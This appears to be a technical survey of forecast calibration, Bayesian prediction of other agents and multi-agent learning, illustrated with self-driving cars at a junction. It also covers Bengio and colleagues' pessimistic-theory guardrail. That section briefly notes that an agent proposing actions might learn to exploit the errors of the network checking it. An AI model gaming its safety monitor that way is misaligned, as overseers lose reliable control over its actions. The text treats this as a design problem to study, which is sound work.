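| Forecast that the driver will pull out | What the driver does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | pulls out | 90 points |
| 49% | pulls out | 51 points |
| 50% | waits | 50 points |
| 80% | waits | 80 points |

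The driver always responds to a given forecast in the same way, so the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and the error is at least 50 percentage points. More data or a better neural network would not help. Yet anyone else who saw the forecast could predict this driver perfectly. Dawid concluded that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction, a phrase Sterkenburg (2017) quotes in a study of universal prediction methods.

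The driver doesn't have to see the forecast to react to it. Foster and Hart (2018) point out in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that an opponent can simulate any forecasting method that doesn't use randomness. A rival company could run such a simulation if it had a copy of the car's software and the same inputs.

The example depends on the sudden change at 50%. Suppose instead that the driver's probability of pulling out falls steadily from 90% at a forecast of 0% to 10% at a forecast of 100%. A forecast of 50% is then correct, because a driver who reads it pulls out half the time. Whenever the driver's probability changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast remains correct after the driver reads it. Such a forecast is a performative equilibrium, and the forecaster only has to find one.

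### Keeping the forecast secret

The forecaster can escape the counterexample by choosing forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a randomised method can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of events. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a zero-sum game, in which the forecaster's loss is the opponent's gain:

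1. Suppose first that the opponent has to reveal its strategy, which may itself be random. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of the opponent's next action and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k.
2. These forecasts are correct apart from rounding, so in the long run they match the observed frequencies closely. The number of rounds has to be much larger than k³, which means well over 1,000 for forecasts in steps of 10 points.
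3. By the minimax theorem, a player who can secure a result knowing the opponent's strategy can secure the same result on average without knowing it, by mixing strategies at random. The forecaster therefore doesn't need the opponent to reveal anything.

The opponent may know the forecasting method and all past forecasts and outcomes. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the opponent may also know the probability that the forecaster will choose each forecast next. But it must act without knowing which forecast the forecaster has drawn. If it sees the draw, the calibration error may never shrink.

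Suppose the software picks a forecast of 49% or 51% with equal probability, and the contrary driver can't see which. If the driver pulls out half the time, both forecasts are off by only about one point. If the driver pulls out more often, both forecasts turn out too low, and the software switches to higher ones.

A self-driving car has difficulty keeping its forecasts secret, because they are meant to influence its driving. If it brakes when the forecast drawn is 51% and drives on when it is 49%, other drivers can tell from its movements which one was drawn. The guarantee then covers only the decisions they make before the car visibly responds.

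Another solution is to relax the definition of calibration. Suppose that it rained on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%, and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Each forecast is badly calibrated on its own, but overall it rained on 90 of 300 days, or 30%. Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts like these before comparing them with how often it rained. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic method can guarantee smooth calibration, even against an opponent who reads every forecast before acting.

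Gupta and Ramdas get a similar result by letting the forecaster announce two nearby probabilities and counting only the one closer to the outcome. Over T rounds, the error beyond a fixed tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for the best randomised methods under the usual rules.

### Calibrated but useless

Foster and Hart note that a forecaster can be smoothly calibrated against the contrary driver by alternating between forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99%. The driver waits after the higher forecast and pulls out after the lower one, and so pulls out half the time, which is close to every forecast.

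Suppose the ego car brakes only when the forecast is above 50%. It then brakes whenever the junction is free and drives on whenever the other driver pulls out, so every decision is wrong even though the smooth calibration error is practically zero. A car that accepted at most a 1% risk would brake every time, so it would avoid the collisions but never cross the junction.

Calibration doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with an event that happens every other round. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated. Forecasts that correctly alternate between 10% and 90% are miscalibrated, because the event happens in 0% and 100% of those rounds respectively, but they are far more useful. Their average squared error is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast.

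A stricter test would also check calibration on parts of the record, such as the rounds just after the other car pulled out, and the constant 50% forecast would fail it. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, a single randomised forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer could carry out. It may take a very long time to do so.

The survey also describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about such tests. If a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of rounds and passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, then a forecaster who knows nothing about them can also pass it at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a car maker's software models other drivers accurately.

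### Two calibrated drivers at a junction

Calibration has stronger consequences when both agents act on their forecasts. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, consider two players who meet repeatedly. Each makes calibrated forecasts of the other and picks the best action for the current round given those forecasts. In the long run, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

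In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal and none gains by disobeying it as long as the others obey, as with drivers at a traffic light. Drivers who make calibrated forecasts of each other and choose the best response to them can reach such an arrangement without a light. In every round where one driver drove on, driving on was the best response to the forecast. By calibration, the other driver's actual behaviour across those rounds matches the average forecast, so driving on was also the best response to what the other driver did.

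Such an equilibrium may still include crashes. Suppose getting through first is worth 1 to a driver, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth -10. Driving on is no worse than waiting as long as the other driver drives on with a probability of at most 1/11. An ordinary traffic light is a correlated equilibrium without crashes. In another correlated equilibrium, both drivers drive on in 1 of every 21 encounters, and each drives on alone in 10 of the others. A driver with a signal to go then faces a crash risk of exactly 1/11, so driving on is still no worse than waiting.

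No correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher crash rate. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 instead of 10, the maximum crash rate falls to 1 in 2,001. Foster and Vohra also prove that, in almost every game, calibrated players can end up at any correlated equilibrium, depending on their forecasting rules. Two calibrated cars might therefore never crash, or they might crash in nearly 5% of encounters.

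The theorem requires each player to use a fixed rule for choosing between equally good actions. Without such a rule, calibrated forecasts can still lead to one-sided results. In matching pennies, one player wins if both coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both players always forecast 50% heads but alternate between heads and tails in step, their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the same player wins every round.

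### How far an opponent can steer a calibrated car

In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) ask how much an agent can gain from someone who trusts calibrated forecasts of its behavior. In each round, a leader chooses a strategy, and a follower forecasts it and picks the action that is best if the forecast is right. The leader's long-run average payoff can't exceed V*, the most it could get by openly committing to a strategy and letting the follower respond. A leader who starts without knowing the follower's preferences can still learn to reach V*.

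This limit protects the follower. Some learning methods guarantee only that the follower does at least as well as it would have with any single fixed action. Against a follower using one of these methods, a leader can do better than V* by creating misleading patterns in its own behaviour. This doesn't work against a calibrated follower because, whenever the follower picks a certain action, that action is on average the best response to what the leader actually does. Foster and Vohra's proof uses much the same reasoning.

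At the junction, a leader who wants to get through first can drive on every time. A calibrated follower forecasts this correctly and always waits, so the cars never crash, but the aggressive one always goes first.

If the leader instead wants to cause crashes, its best strategy is to drive on in just under 1/11 of encounters. The follower still drives on because the risk is worth taking, so almost 1 encounter in 11 ends in a crash. Calibration thus limits a saboteur to the crash risk that the follower has chosen to accept, which is about 1 in 1,000 if the follower assigns a crash a payoff of −1,000. This limit holds only in the long run, and only if the saboteur can't see the current forecast before acting.

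Learning to reach V* may take the leader a very long time. One term in Haghtalab and colleagues' bound shrinks only as T^(−1/14), where T is the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about 10¹⁴ times as many rounds. The leader can learn faster if the follower's forecasts adapt quickly, so better forecasting can make a car easier for the leader to influence.

They also construct forecasts that are calibrated over every stretch of rounds, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the stretch's length. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is about 10 percentage points over 100 rounds and 1 point over 10,000. An opponent can therefore concentrate errors only in short stretches, whereas against adaptive conformal inference it can go a long time without causing errors and then cause them all later.

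### If behaviour changes only occasionally

Methods that guard against every possible opponent are less accurate than necessary when the other agents rarely change. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) presents methods that adjust to the amount of change without knowing it in advance. Their total calibration error over T rounds grows at most as √(WT) if the true probability stays constant within each of W periods, and at most as T^(2/3) for arbitrary behaviour. The table applies these rates to a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

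| Behaviour of the other agent | Total error | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 1,000 | 0.10 points |
| Changes once | 1,414 | 0.14 points |
| Changes 24 times | 5,000 | 0.50 points |
| Arbitrary | 10,000 | 1.00 point |

A few software updates by another company would therefore do little harm to long-run calibration. But with about a hundred or more changes in a million rounds, this bound is no better than the one for arbitrary behaviour.

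A second bound on the total error over T rounds, √T + (TC)^(1/3), helps when the true probability changes often but only slightly or briefly. C is the sum, over all rounds, of the distance between the true probability and its median. If the probability is 20 percentage points from the median in 5,000 scattered rounds out of a million, and at the median in the rest, C is 1,000 and the bound is about 2,000, or 0.2 percentage points per round.

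Liu and colleagues cite a proof that if behaviour can be arbitrary, no method can guarantee a total error that grows more slowly than T^0.54, whereas growth of √T is achievable when behaviour never changes. They also cite a proof that some method does slightly better than T^(2/3) on arbitrary behaviour, but nobody has yet given an explicit algorithm for it.

If an agent reacts to the ego car, its probabilities may change in every round, and then only the rate for arbitrary behaviour applies. Even that rate assumes the other agent acts without seeing the current forecast, so it doesn't apply to the contrary driver at the junction.

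## When do Bayesian bounds on other agents hold?

Methods that allow for every possible behaviour can guarantee little about any single encounter. A Bayesian predictor makes the stronger assumption that the other agent follows one of a list of strategies. If the true strategy is on the list, the predictor's total error over all future encounters is bounded. Otherwise, it can grow increasingly certain of a wrong forecast.

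A strategy here is any rule that turns the history of past encounters into probabilities for the agent's next action. The history includes what the ego car did, so a strategy can describe an agent that reacts to the car or learns from past encounters. For example, a driver might start by pulling out 5% of the time and add one percentage point whenever the ego car yields. The list only has to include this fixed rule, even though the driver's behaviour keeps changing.

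### The price of not knowing the strategy

The bound uses log loss. If the forecast gave probability q to the action the agent took, the loss is −ln q nats. It is 0 for a forecast of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%.

Let P(x) be the probability of a whole sequence of actions x under the true strategy, and w the prior weight of that strategy. The predictor's own probability for the sequence, M(x), is the weighted average over all strategies on the list. One term of this average is w · P(x) and no term is negative, so

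M(x) ≥ w · P(x), and therefore −ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w).

The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses in its rounds, so the predictor loses at most ln(1/w) more in total than someone who knew the true strategy from the start, however long the sequence is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) derives this bound and many of its consequences. The argument doesn't require rounds to resemble one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) stresses this advantage when other agents learn.

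Suppose the list contains about a million equally likely strategies, so that w is 2⁻²⁰. The total excess loss is then at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.86 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a forecast at total variation distance d from the true probabilities has an expected excess loss of at least 2d² in that round. An error of 0.1 or more therefore adds at least 0.02 nats, so the expected number of rounds with such an error is at most 13.86/0.02, or about 693. Doubling the length of the list raises the bound on total loss by only 0.69 nats and the bound on the number of rounds by about 35.

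Leike gives a simpler limit for agents that never act at random. Whenever the predictor's most likely action is wrong, the predictor has given the true action a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that step is at least 0.69 nats. If it gives the correct model of the agent a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, it can make at most 20 such errors.

Very broad lists are expensive, though. The best-known universal prior, by Ray Solomonoff, covers every computable strategy and gives a strategy a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵏ if the shortest program for it has k bits. If another company's driving software takes up a megabyte and nothing shorter reproduces its behaviour, k is 8 million. The limit on rounds with an error of 0.1 or more is then about 277 million, which is no use to a car maker. (Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute exactly.)

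### When the errors come

The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose a rival's car waits at the junction in the first 100,000 encounters and pulls out in every encounter after that. The predictor gives this strategy a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and puts all its remaining probability on "always waits". Both strategies predict the same actions for the first 100,000 encounters, so the predictor makes almost no error but gets no evidence about which strategy is true. In the next encounter, it puts the chance of pulling out at about one in a million, and the ego car drives on. The loss in that round is 13.9 nats, the full amount the bound allows. The predictor makes no errors afterwards, so the bound holds.

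The root-mean-square error over the first t rounds is at most about √(6.93/t), or 2.6 percentage points over 10,000 rounds. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) proves that forecasts converge at the rate 1/√t "with density one", meaning in all rounds except some whose share of the total shrinks to zero. Those exceptions may include the round in which a crash happens.

The bound also covers only what happens under the ego car's actual driving. If the car always yields, a courteous driver and a reckless one may behave identically towards it, so the predictor can't distinguish them. Its forecasts are accurate while the car keeps yielding, but they don't show what would happen if it stopped. Engineers who want to use such a predictor to approve a bolder policy lack the relevant records, as do those who reweight old encounters.

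### A grain of truth

A predictor has a grain of truth if it gives the other agent's true strategy positive prior probability. A slightly weaker condition, absolute continuity, requires only that the prior give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true strategy. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that absolute continuity is enough for the predictor's beliefs about the entire future to converge to the truth.

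Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied this result to games. Two players repeat the same game forever. Each knows their own payoffs, updates their beliefs about the other's strategy by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer show that if both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict future play accurately and play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which neither would gain by changing strategy alone.

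For a safety engineer, the accurate prediction is more useful than the Nash equilibrium, which can include crashes. In the earlier junction game, where getting through first is worth 1 and a crash −10, one equilibrium has each driver independently drive on with probability 1/11. They then crash in 1 of 121 encounters, even though each correctly predicts the other's probability of driving on.

This condition is hard to meet. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) proved the convergence in another way to clarify the role of absolute continuity, and concluded that this role casts doubt on the relevance of the result. No prior can give positive weight to every strategy. The contrary driver from the previous section, who calculates the forecast and does the opposite, makes the predictor's top guess wrong every time. Any positive weight on that strategy would limit the number of wrong guesses (a weight of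 2⁻²⁰ would allow only 20), so its weight must be zero. If the predictor's rivals are also Bayesian learners, it must also find a list that includes strategies as complex as its own.

Some predictors do well without a strict grain of truth. Suppose a driver pulls out with a fixed but unknown probability, and the predictor considers all values from 0% to 100% equally likely. The true value then has a prior probability of zero. The total excess loss after n rounds is still at most ln(n + 1), or 6.9 nats after 1,000 rounds, so the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero. This predictor fails when the probability isn't fixed.

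### Certain and wrong

Suppose the driver pulls out in 5% of the first 1,000 encounters and, after a software update, in 40% of later ones. The predictor still assumes a fixed probability. After k pull-outs in n encounters, its posterior for that probability is a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, with mean (k + 1)/(n + 2). The table assumes pull-outs occur at exactly the expected rate, and its upper limit is the 95th percentile of the posterior.

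| Encounters so far | Estimate | Upper limit | True probability in the latest encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9% | 10.1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 6.3% | 5% |
| 1,100 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 22.5% | 24.1% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 36.5% | 37.3% | 40% |

In the first 1,000 encounters, the gap between the estimate and the upper limit narrows from 4.2 points to 1.2, as it should. After the update, the gap stays below 2 points while the estimate is off by more than 30. The upper limit doesn't reach 40% again until roughly 190,000 encounters have passed.

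An ego car that drives on whenever the upper limit is below 10% keeps doing so for about 110 encounters after the update. The other driver pulls out in about 44 of them, but a 10% limit implies at most 11. With a longer record of 10,000 calm encounters before the update instead of 1,000, the upper limit takes even longer to reach 10%, about 1,500 encounters.

The predictor becomes certain even when no strategy on its list is close to the truth. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that, with independent data, the probability concentrates on whichever strategies are closest. Suppose the list contains only "pulls out 5% of the time" and "pulls out 10% of the time", with equal weights, and the truth is 40%. After 50 typical encounters, the odds in favour of 10% are about 200,000 to 1. The predictor's own figures then look excellent and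 don't reveal the failure, much as Dawid's result about coherent forecasters would suggest.

### Forgetting, change points and tempering

Engineers can make the predictor give older encounters less weight. If they multiply all past counts by 0.995 before each new encounter, the whole record never counts for more than 200 encounters. In the example, the upper limit then passes 10% about nine encounters after the update instead of 110, and the other driver pulls out about four times in the meantime instead of 44. But for a driver who stays at 5%, the upper limit remains at about 8.3%, however much data the engineers collect. They also have to choose how quickly to reduce the weight of old encounters without knowing how fast the other agent will change.

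A change-point model includes changes in the driver's behavior among its hypotheses. Suppose the predictor assumes that in every round there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the driver switches to a new probability, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. In a sense, this restores a grain of truth. For the driver in the example, the prior weight of a single switch at the right moment adds 8.9 nats to the loss over 2,000 encounters, and learning the two probabilities adds at most 6.9 nats each. The total is at most 23 nats, compared with about 195 nats or more for the model with a fixed probability.

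Each further change can increase the total loss by up to about 14 nats, so the average loss no longer shrinks to zero if the driver keeps changing. The first encounters after a change also remain unprotected. The model always puts the chance of a switch in the next round at 1 in 1,000, so after 1,000 calm encounters it still forecasts a pull-out at about 5%. Each encounter at the new rate provides on average 0.56 nats of evidence that the rate has changed from 5% to 40%. Overcoming odds of 1,000 to 1 against a change takes 6.9 nats, or about a dozen encounters. The model treats the timing of a change as random, even if a rival chooses the moment that does the most damage.

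Tempering slows learning by raising the probability of the data to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, 1,000 encounters count as 100, and the upper limit before the update is 10.1% instead of 6.3%. This helps if successive encounters are less independent than the model assumes. It helps little when the other system changes, because it reduces the weight of old and new encounters equally. A hundred encounters after the update, the tempered estimate is 8.9% and its upper limit is about 14%, while the true probability is 40%.

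### Measuring how well the model fits

Robotics researchers have developed a repair that doesn't require a list of all the ways a person might behave. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a model in which a person usually takes steps that lead efficiently to a goal. Each possible step u has a score Q(u), and the person takes it with a probability proportional to

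e^(βQ(u)).

If β is 0, the person wanders at random, and if β is very large, they always take the best step. Psychologists and economists read β as a measure of rationality. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, and the robot updates its belief about β after every step the person takes.

For example, suppose the direct step scores 0 and four other steps score −1. With β = 10, the person takes the direct step 99.98% of the time, and with β = 0.05 only 21% of the time. If the robot's model includes only these two values and starts with them equally likely, ten direct steps raise the odds in favour of high confidence to about 6.5 million to 1. Each sidestep then divides the odds by more than 4,000, so two sidesteps make low confidence more likely. The predicted positions spread out, and the robot keeps more distance. It can do this without identifying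 the reason for the sidesteps, which could be a puddle or an unknown destination.

After 100 direct steps, reversing the odds would take 19 sidesteps, the same problem as with the driver who switches to 40%. Fisac and colleagues therefore let the belief drift slightly back towards equal weights between steps. If each drift mixes in 1% of an equal split, the probability of low confidence never falls below 0.5%, and a single sidestep makes low confidence about 22 times as likely as high confidence.

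They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal the quadcopter knew, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill it didn't know about, the quadcopter kept farther from them and reached its goal sooner with the adaptive method than with either fixed value. When people headed for an unknown destination, the distances were similar, but the quadcopter reached its goal several seconds sooner with the adaptive method.

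These tests could not show how people react to the quadcopter, because the walks were recordings, and the model assumes that people don't react. The stated collision limit of 1% is also approximate. The planner uses the highest collision probability at any one moment as the probability for the whole flight. With ten moments at 0.9% each, the planner's estimate would be 0.9%, although the probability for the flight would be 8.6% if the moments were independent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this method is optimistic. They argue that the error is reduced because a person's positions at successive moments are closely related, and that the robot can replan before a collision.

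*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis, connects it to the set of positions a person could physically reach, and demonstrates the method with a small quadcopter flying near a pedestrian. The paper describes the resulting paths as collision-free with the chosen probability "to a good approximation".

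Lowering the model's confidence does not prepare the robot for the worst case. With β = 0, the lowest level of confidence, the model expects a person to move at random. A person choosing randomly among five possible steps has about a one in ten million chance of taking ten in a row towards the robot, while someone chasing the robot does so every time. The robot can correct its forecast as the person approaches, but a forecast made in advance practically rules out the pursuit.

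Confidence estimates can still help when a predictor makes an obvious mistake. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a car that approaches an intersection at 21 metres per second with the right of way. A second car starts to enter the intersection while the cars around it stay behind the stop line. A neural network predicts that the second car will stay put because its neighbours do. When it moves, the confidence estimate drops sharply, and the first car detects the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line. Without the estimate, the first car detects the danger at 5.83 metres and crashes even with maximum braking. Stopping from that speed takes about 28 metres at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared.

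Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), the robot also infers how it and the human influence each other, so the person may react to the robot. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, infer a person's goal and β together. They compute 125 forecasts per second on a graphics processor, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. This speed lets a robot respond to several people at once. But they hold the beliefs about goals and confidence fixed within each forecast, so new information can change only the next one.

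### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible theory

All the predictors so far average over their hypotheses, so an unlikely hypothesis has little influence even if it predicts a disaster. Bengio and colleagues propose instead to judge an action by the probability of harm under the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible. They use "theory" to mean a complete account of how the data arise, which could include the strategies of other agents. A guardrail would reject any action for which this probability is too high.

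Their main bound does not assume that the data are independent or that behaviour stays the same. It relies on the true theory's posterior probability never falling below δw, with probability at least 1 − δ, where w is the theory's prior weight. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. Because that total is at most 1, if α is below δw, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one.

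Suppose three theories about another driver remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of a crash if the car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90% | 0.1% |
| Distracted | 9% | 5% |
| Aggressive | 1% | 60% |

The ordinary Bayesian average is 1.1%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops the aggressive theory and reports 5%. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three theories and reports 60%.

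The guarantee usually requires a much smaller α. With a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 5%, α has to be below about 1 in 20 million. With an α that small, the car in the earlier example would have taken into account the theory that the rival pulls out after 100,000 encounters, and it would have braked in time. But if the list also contained a similar theory for every other number of encounters, with comparable weights, the car would have braked in each of the 100,000 earlier encounters too.

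Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game of chance with ten possible actions, where a reward above a threshold triggers an explosion and ends the game. The true reward rule was always one of 1,024 candidates, all equally likely at first. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rarely intervened when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. These values also had no theoretical protection, because with a prior weight of 1/1,024 the bound guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. For large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

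To choose α, engineers need a lower limit on the prior weight of the true theory, without knowing which theory that is. If the true theory isn't on the list, no choice of α gives a guarantee. Bengio and colleagues also list open practical problems, such as calculating posterior probabilities for realistic theories and limiting excessive caution. A neural network would probably have to approximate the calculation, and the agent that proposes the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

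## Can agents that are all learning predict one another?

A Bayesian predictor does well if the other agent's strategy is among those it considers possible. But if the other agent is also learning, each agent's strategy depends on its forecasts of the other. Whether both can predict well depends largely on the game they are playing. In some games where each gains by surprising the other, at least one of them keeps making bad forecasts forever, whatever learning method it uses. If both gain by being predictable, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road, they can learn to predict each other.

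### Matching pennies for ice cream

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, begin with matching pennies, a game in which A wins if the two coins match and B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the game has one equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can foresee the other's next move, but each knows the odds, which is all that good prediction requires.

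Prediction becomes difficult when the players don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose A and B each show a coin once a day. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize. For ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads.

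If A predicts that B will show tails, A shows tails to match. A good predictor in B's position expects this and shows heads, so A's forecast fails because A acted on it. The two players' firm forecasts can never both be correct, because one player always loses, and that player would have shown the other side of the coin after a correct forecast.

To escape, at least one player has to choose at random, and a rational player does so only if showing heads and showing tails are worth exactly the same to them. Suppose B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will show heads. If we ignore the cost of buying prizes for A, B is indifferent only if a coke is worth 0.873/0.127, or about 6.874, times as much as a bag of chips. At 6.9 times, B shows tails for certain. B's forecast depends only on past moves and initial beliefs, so on any given day it can take only finitely many values, and for each value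 B is indifferent at only one exact ratio. If B's tastes come from a continuous range, the probability that they match one of these ratios is zero.

So both players make a definite choice every day, and one of them loses. If the prizes are worth about the same, the loser must have given a probability of about 50% or more to a move that the winner was certain not to make. Over 1,000 days, at least one player therefore makes 500 or more forecasts that are off by about 50 percentage points or more. (This assumes that the players care only about today's prize.)

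### The theorem

Foster and Young compare each forecast with the opponent's intentions. Let p_t be the forecast for round t and q_t the probabilities with which the opponent's strategy actually chooses its moves. A player learns to predict if, with probability 1,

(1/T) · Σ |p_t − q_t|² → 0 as T → ∞,

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T. The definition permits mistakes as long as they become rare. A player who is off by 50 points only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on still learns to predict, but one who is off by 50 points in every tenth round doesn't. This is stricter than calibration, which a constant forecast of 50% achieves against an opponent who strictly alternates.

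The theorem starts with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each move a positive probability, then adds small random changes to the payoffs. The changes are drawn once from a continuous distribution before play begins, and each player knows only their own payoffs. The players optimise exactly, may plan ahead, and learn about each other only from observed moves. If the changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

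Planning ahead makes the proof harder, because players might follow predictable patterns for the sake of later rewards. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose both players predict well over a long stretch of rounds. Each can secure a payoff of about zero by choosing at random, and their payoffs add up to about zero, so neither can expect much more than zero.
2. If one of them were almost certain to make a particular move, the other would foresee it, win that round and choose at random afterwards. That would earn more than step 1 allows.
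3. Both must therefore randomise throughout the stretch, which requires exact indifference, and almost no randomly drawn payoffs produce it.

The result holds for any learning method, Bayesian or otherwise. Even a player who knows how tastes vary in the population and updates this knowledge correctly can fail to predict an opponent. A 50% forecast of heads may be right on average over all opponents who would have produced the same record, even though half of them are certain to show heads and the other half tails.

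But the theorem shows only that the two predictors can't both be good, so a car maker can't conclude that its own will be the bad one. For games in general, Foster and Young prove something much weaker. If the random changes follow a normal distribution, they can turn any game into one like matching pennies, so the probability of failure is positive but may be tiny.

### Beliefs that leave out the best reply

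Kalai and Lehrer showed that Bayesian players learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Nachbar (1996) then asked whether players could meet this condition simply by being open-minded, in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*.

Suppose each player is sure that the other tosses a biased coin but considers every bias possible, so each could learn any bias. Each player's best reply is not to randomize but to show whichever side currently looks better, switching when the estimate of the other's bias crosses a threshold. Neither player therefore behaves like the coin that the other believes in. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, remarks that it is as if both were sure of being the more sophisticated player.

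The general theorem concerns the set of strategies that the players consider possible. Ideally, this set would meet three conditions:

- The players can learn to predict any strategy in it.
- It contains a nearly optimal strategy for each player, given that player's beliefs.
- It is broad. Along with any strategy, it contains trivial variants, such as the same program with heads and tails swapped. It treats both players alike, and for every strategy that randomises it contains a similar one that doesn't.

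In many games, no beliefs allow all three. This holds for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, battle of the sexes and many coordination games, however patient the players are. It also holds for any other game in which neither player has a weakly dominant move (one that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does), provided the players are impatient enough. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is an exception because defecting is weakly dominant.

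The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any deterministic strategy A uses in matching pennies, B has a strategy that computes A's move and plays the opposite side. If A learned to predict this twin, A would see that its strategy loses every round, while choosing at random would break even on average. A's strategy can therefore be optimal only if A's beliefs prevent A from learning to predict the twin. But the twin is A's program with the output swapped, so a broad set of strategies that contains one also contains the other.

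Suppose two car makers each prepare their software for every possible driving program of up to one megabyte. In a game that the theorem covers, at least one maker's best reply to its beliefs is a program larger than a megabyte, which the other maker hasn't prepared for. The same problem arises if the limit is two megabytes. Nachbar claims only that successful prediction isn't guaranteed, not that failure is certain or even likely. Players can always succeed if their beliefs already agree before the game starts, but then learning doesn't explain their success.

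### When it helps to be predictable

Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to learn the behaviour that results when both optimise, not to predict every strategy in the set.

On the narrow road, each car keeps to its own left or right, and they pass safely if both choose the same side. The evil twin of a car that always keeps right is one that always keeps left. It crashes every time and harms itself as much as the other car, so a driver who disliked crashes would stop after learning the pattern. A predictor can therefore ignore this possibility without loss. In matching pennies, the evil twin benefits from its behavior, so a predictor can't ignore it.

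Norman's criterion amounts to whether being predictable hurts a player. Suppose the player announces its next move and the opponent then chooses its own best reply. If even the best announcement leaves the player with less than it could guarantee by choosing at random, and this holds for both players, the conflict between learning and optimising remains, at least for impatient players. In the table, a crash is worth −10 and a safe pass on the narrow road is worth 0. The junction game is the earlier one, in which getting through first is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.

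| Game | Guaranteed payoff | Payoff after the best announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies for a dollar | 0 | −1 |
| Narrow road | −5 | 0 |
| Junction | 0 | 1 |

Only matching pennies meets the condition for a conflict. At the junction, a driver even gains by announcing that it will drive on, because the other driver then prefers to wait.

For coordination games such as the narrow road, Norman proves that quite crude beliefs can work. Each player can start by assigning equal probability to every strategy that looks back at most a fixed number of rounds, as long as this number is large enough and both players know it. Without a known limit, an opponent's strategy could always produce something new in the distant future. The proof uses strategies in which the players choose at random until they match once and then stay matched. If two cars did this with equal odds, they would crash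 once on average before they agreed on a side, so a game that is harmless in the long run can still be dangerous while the agents are learning it.

### Players who are almost rational

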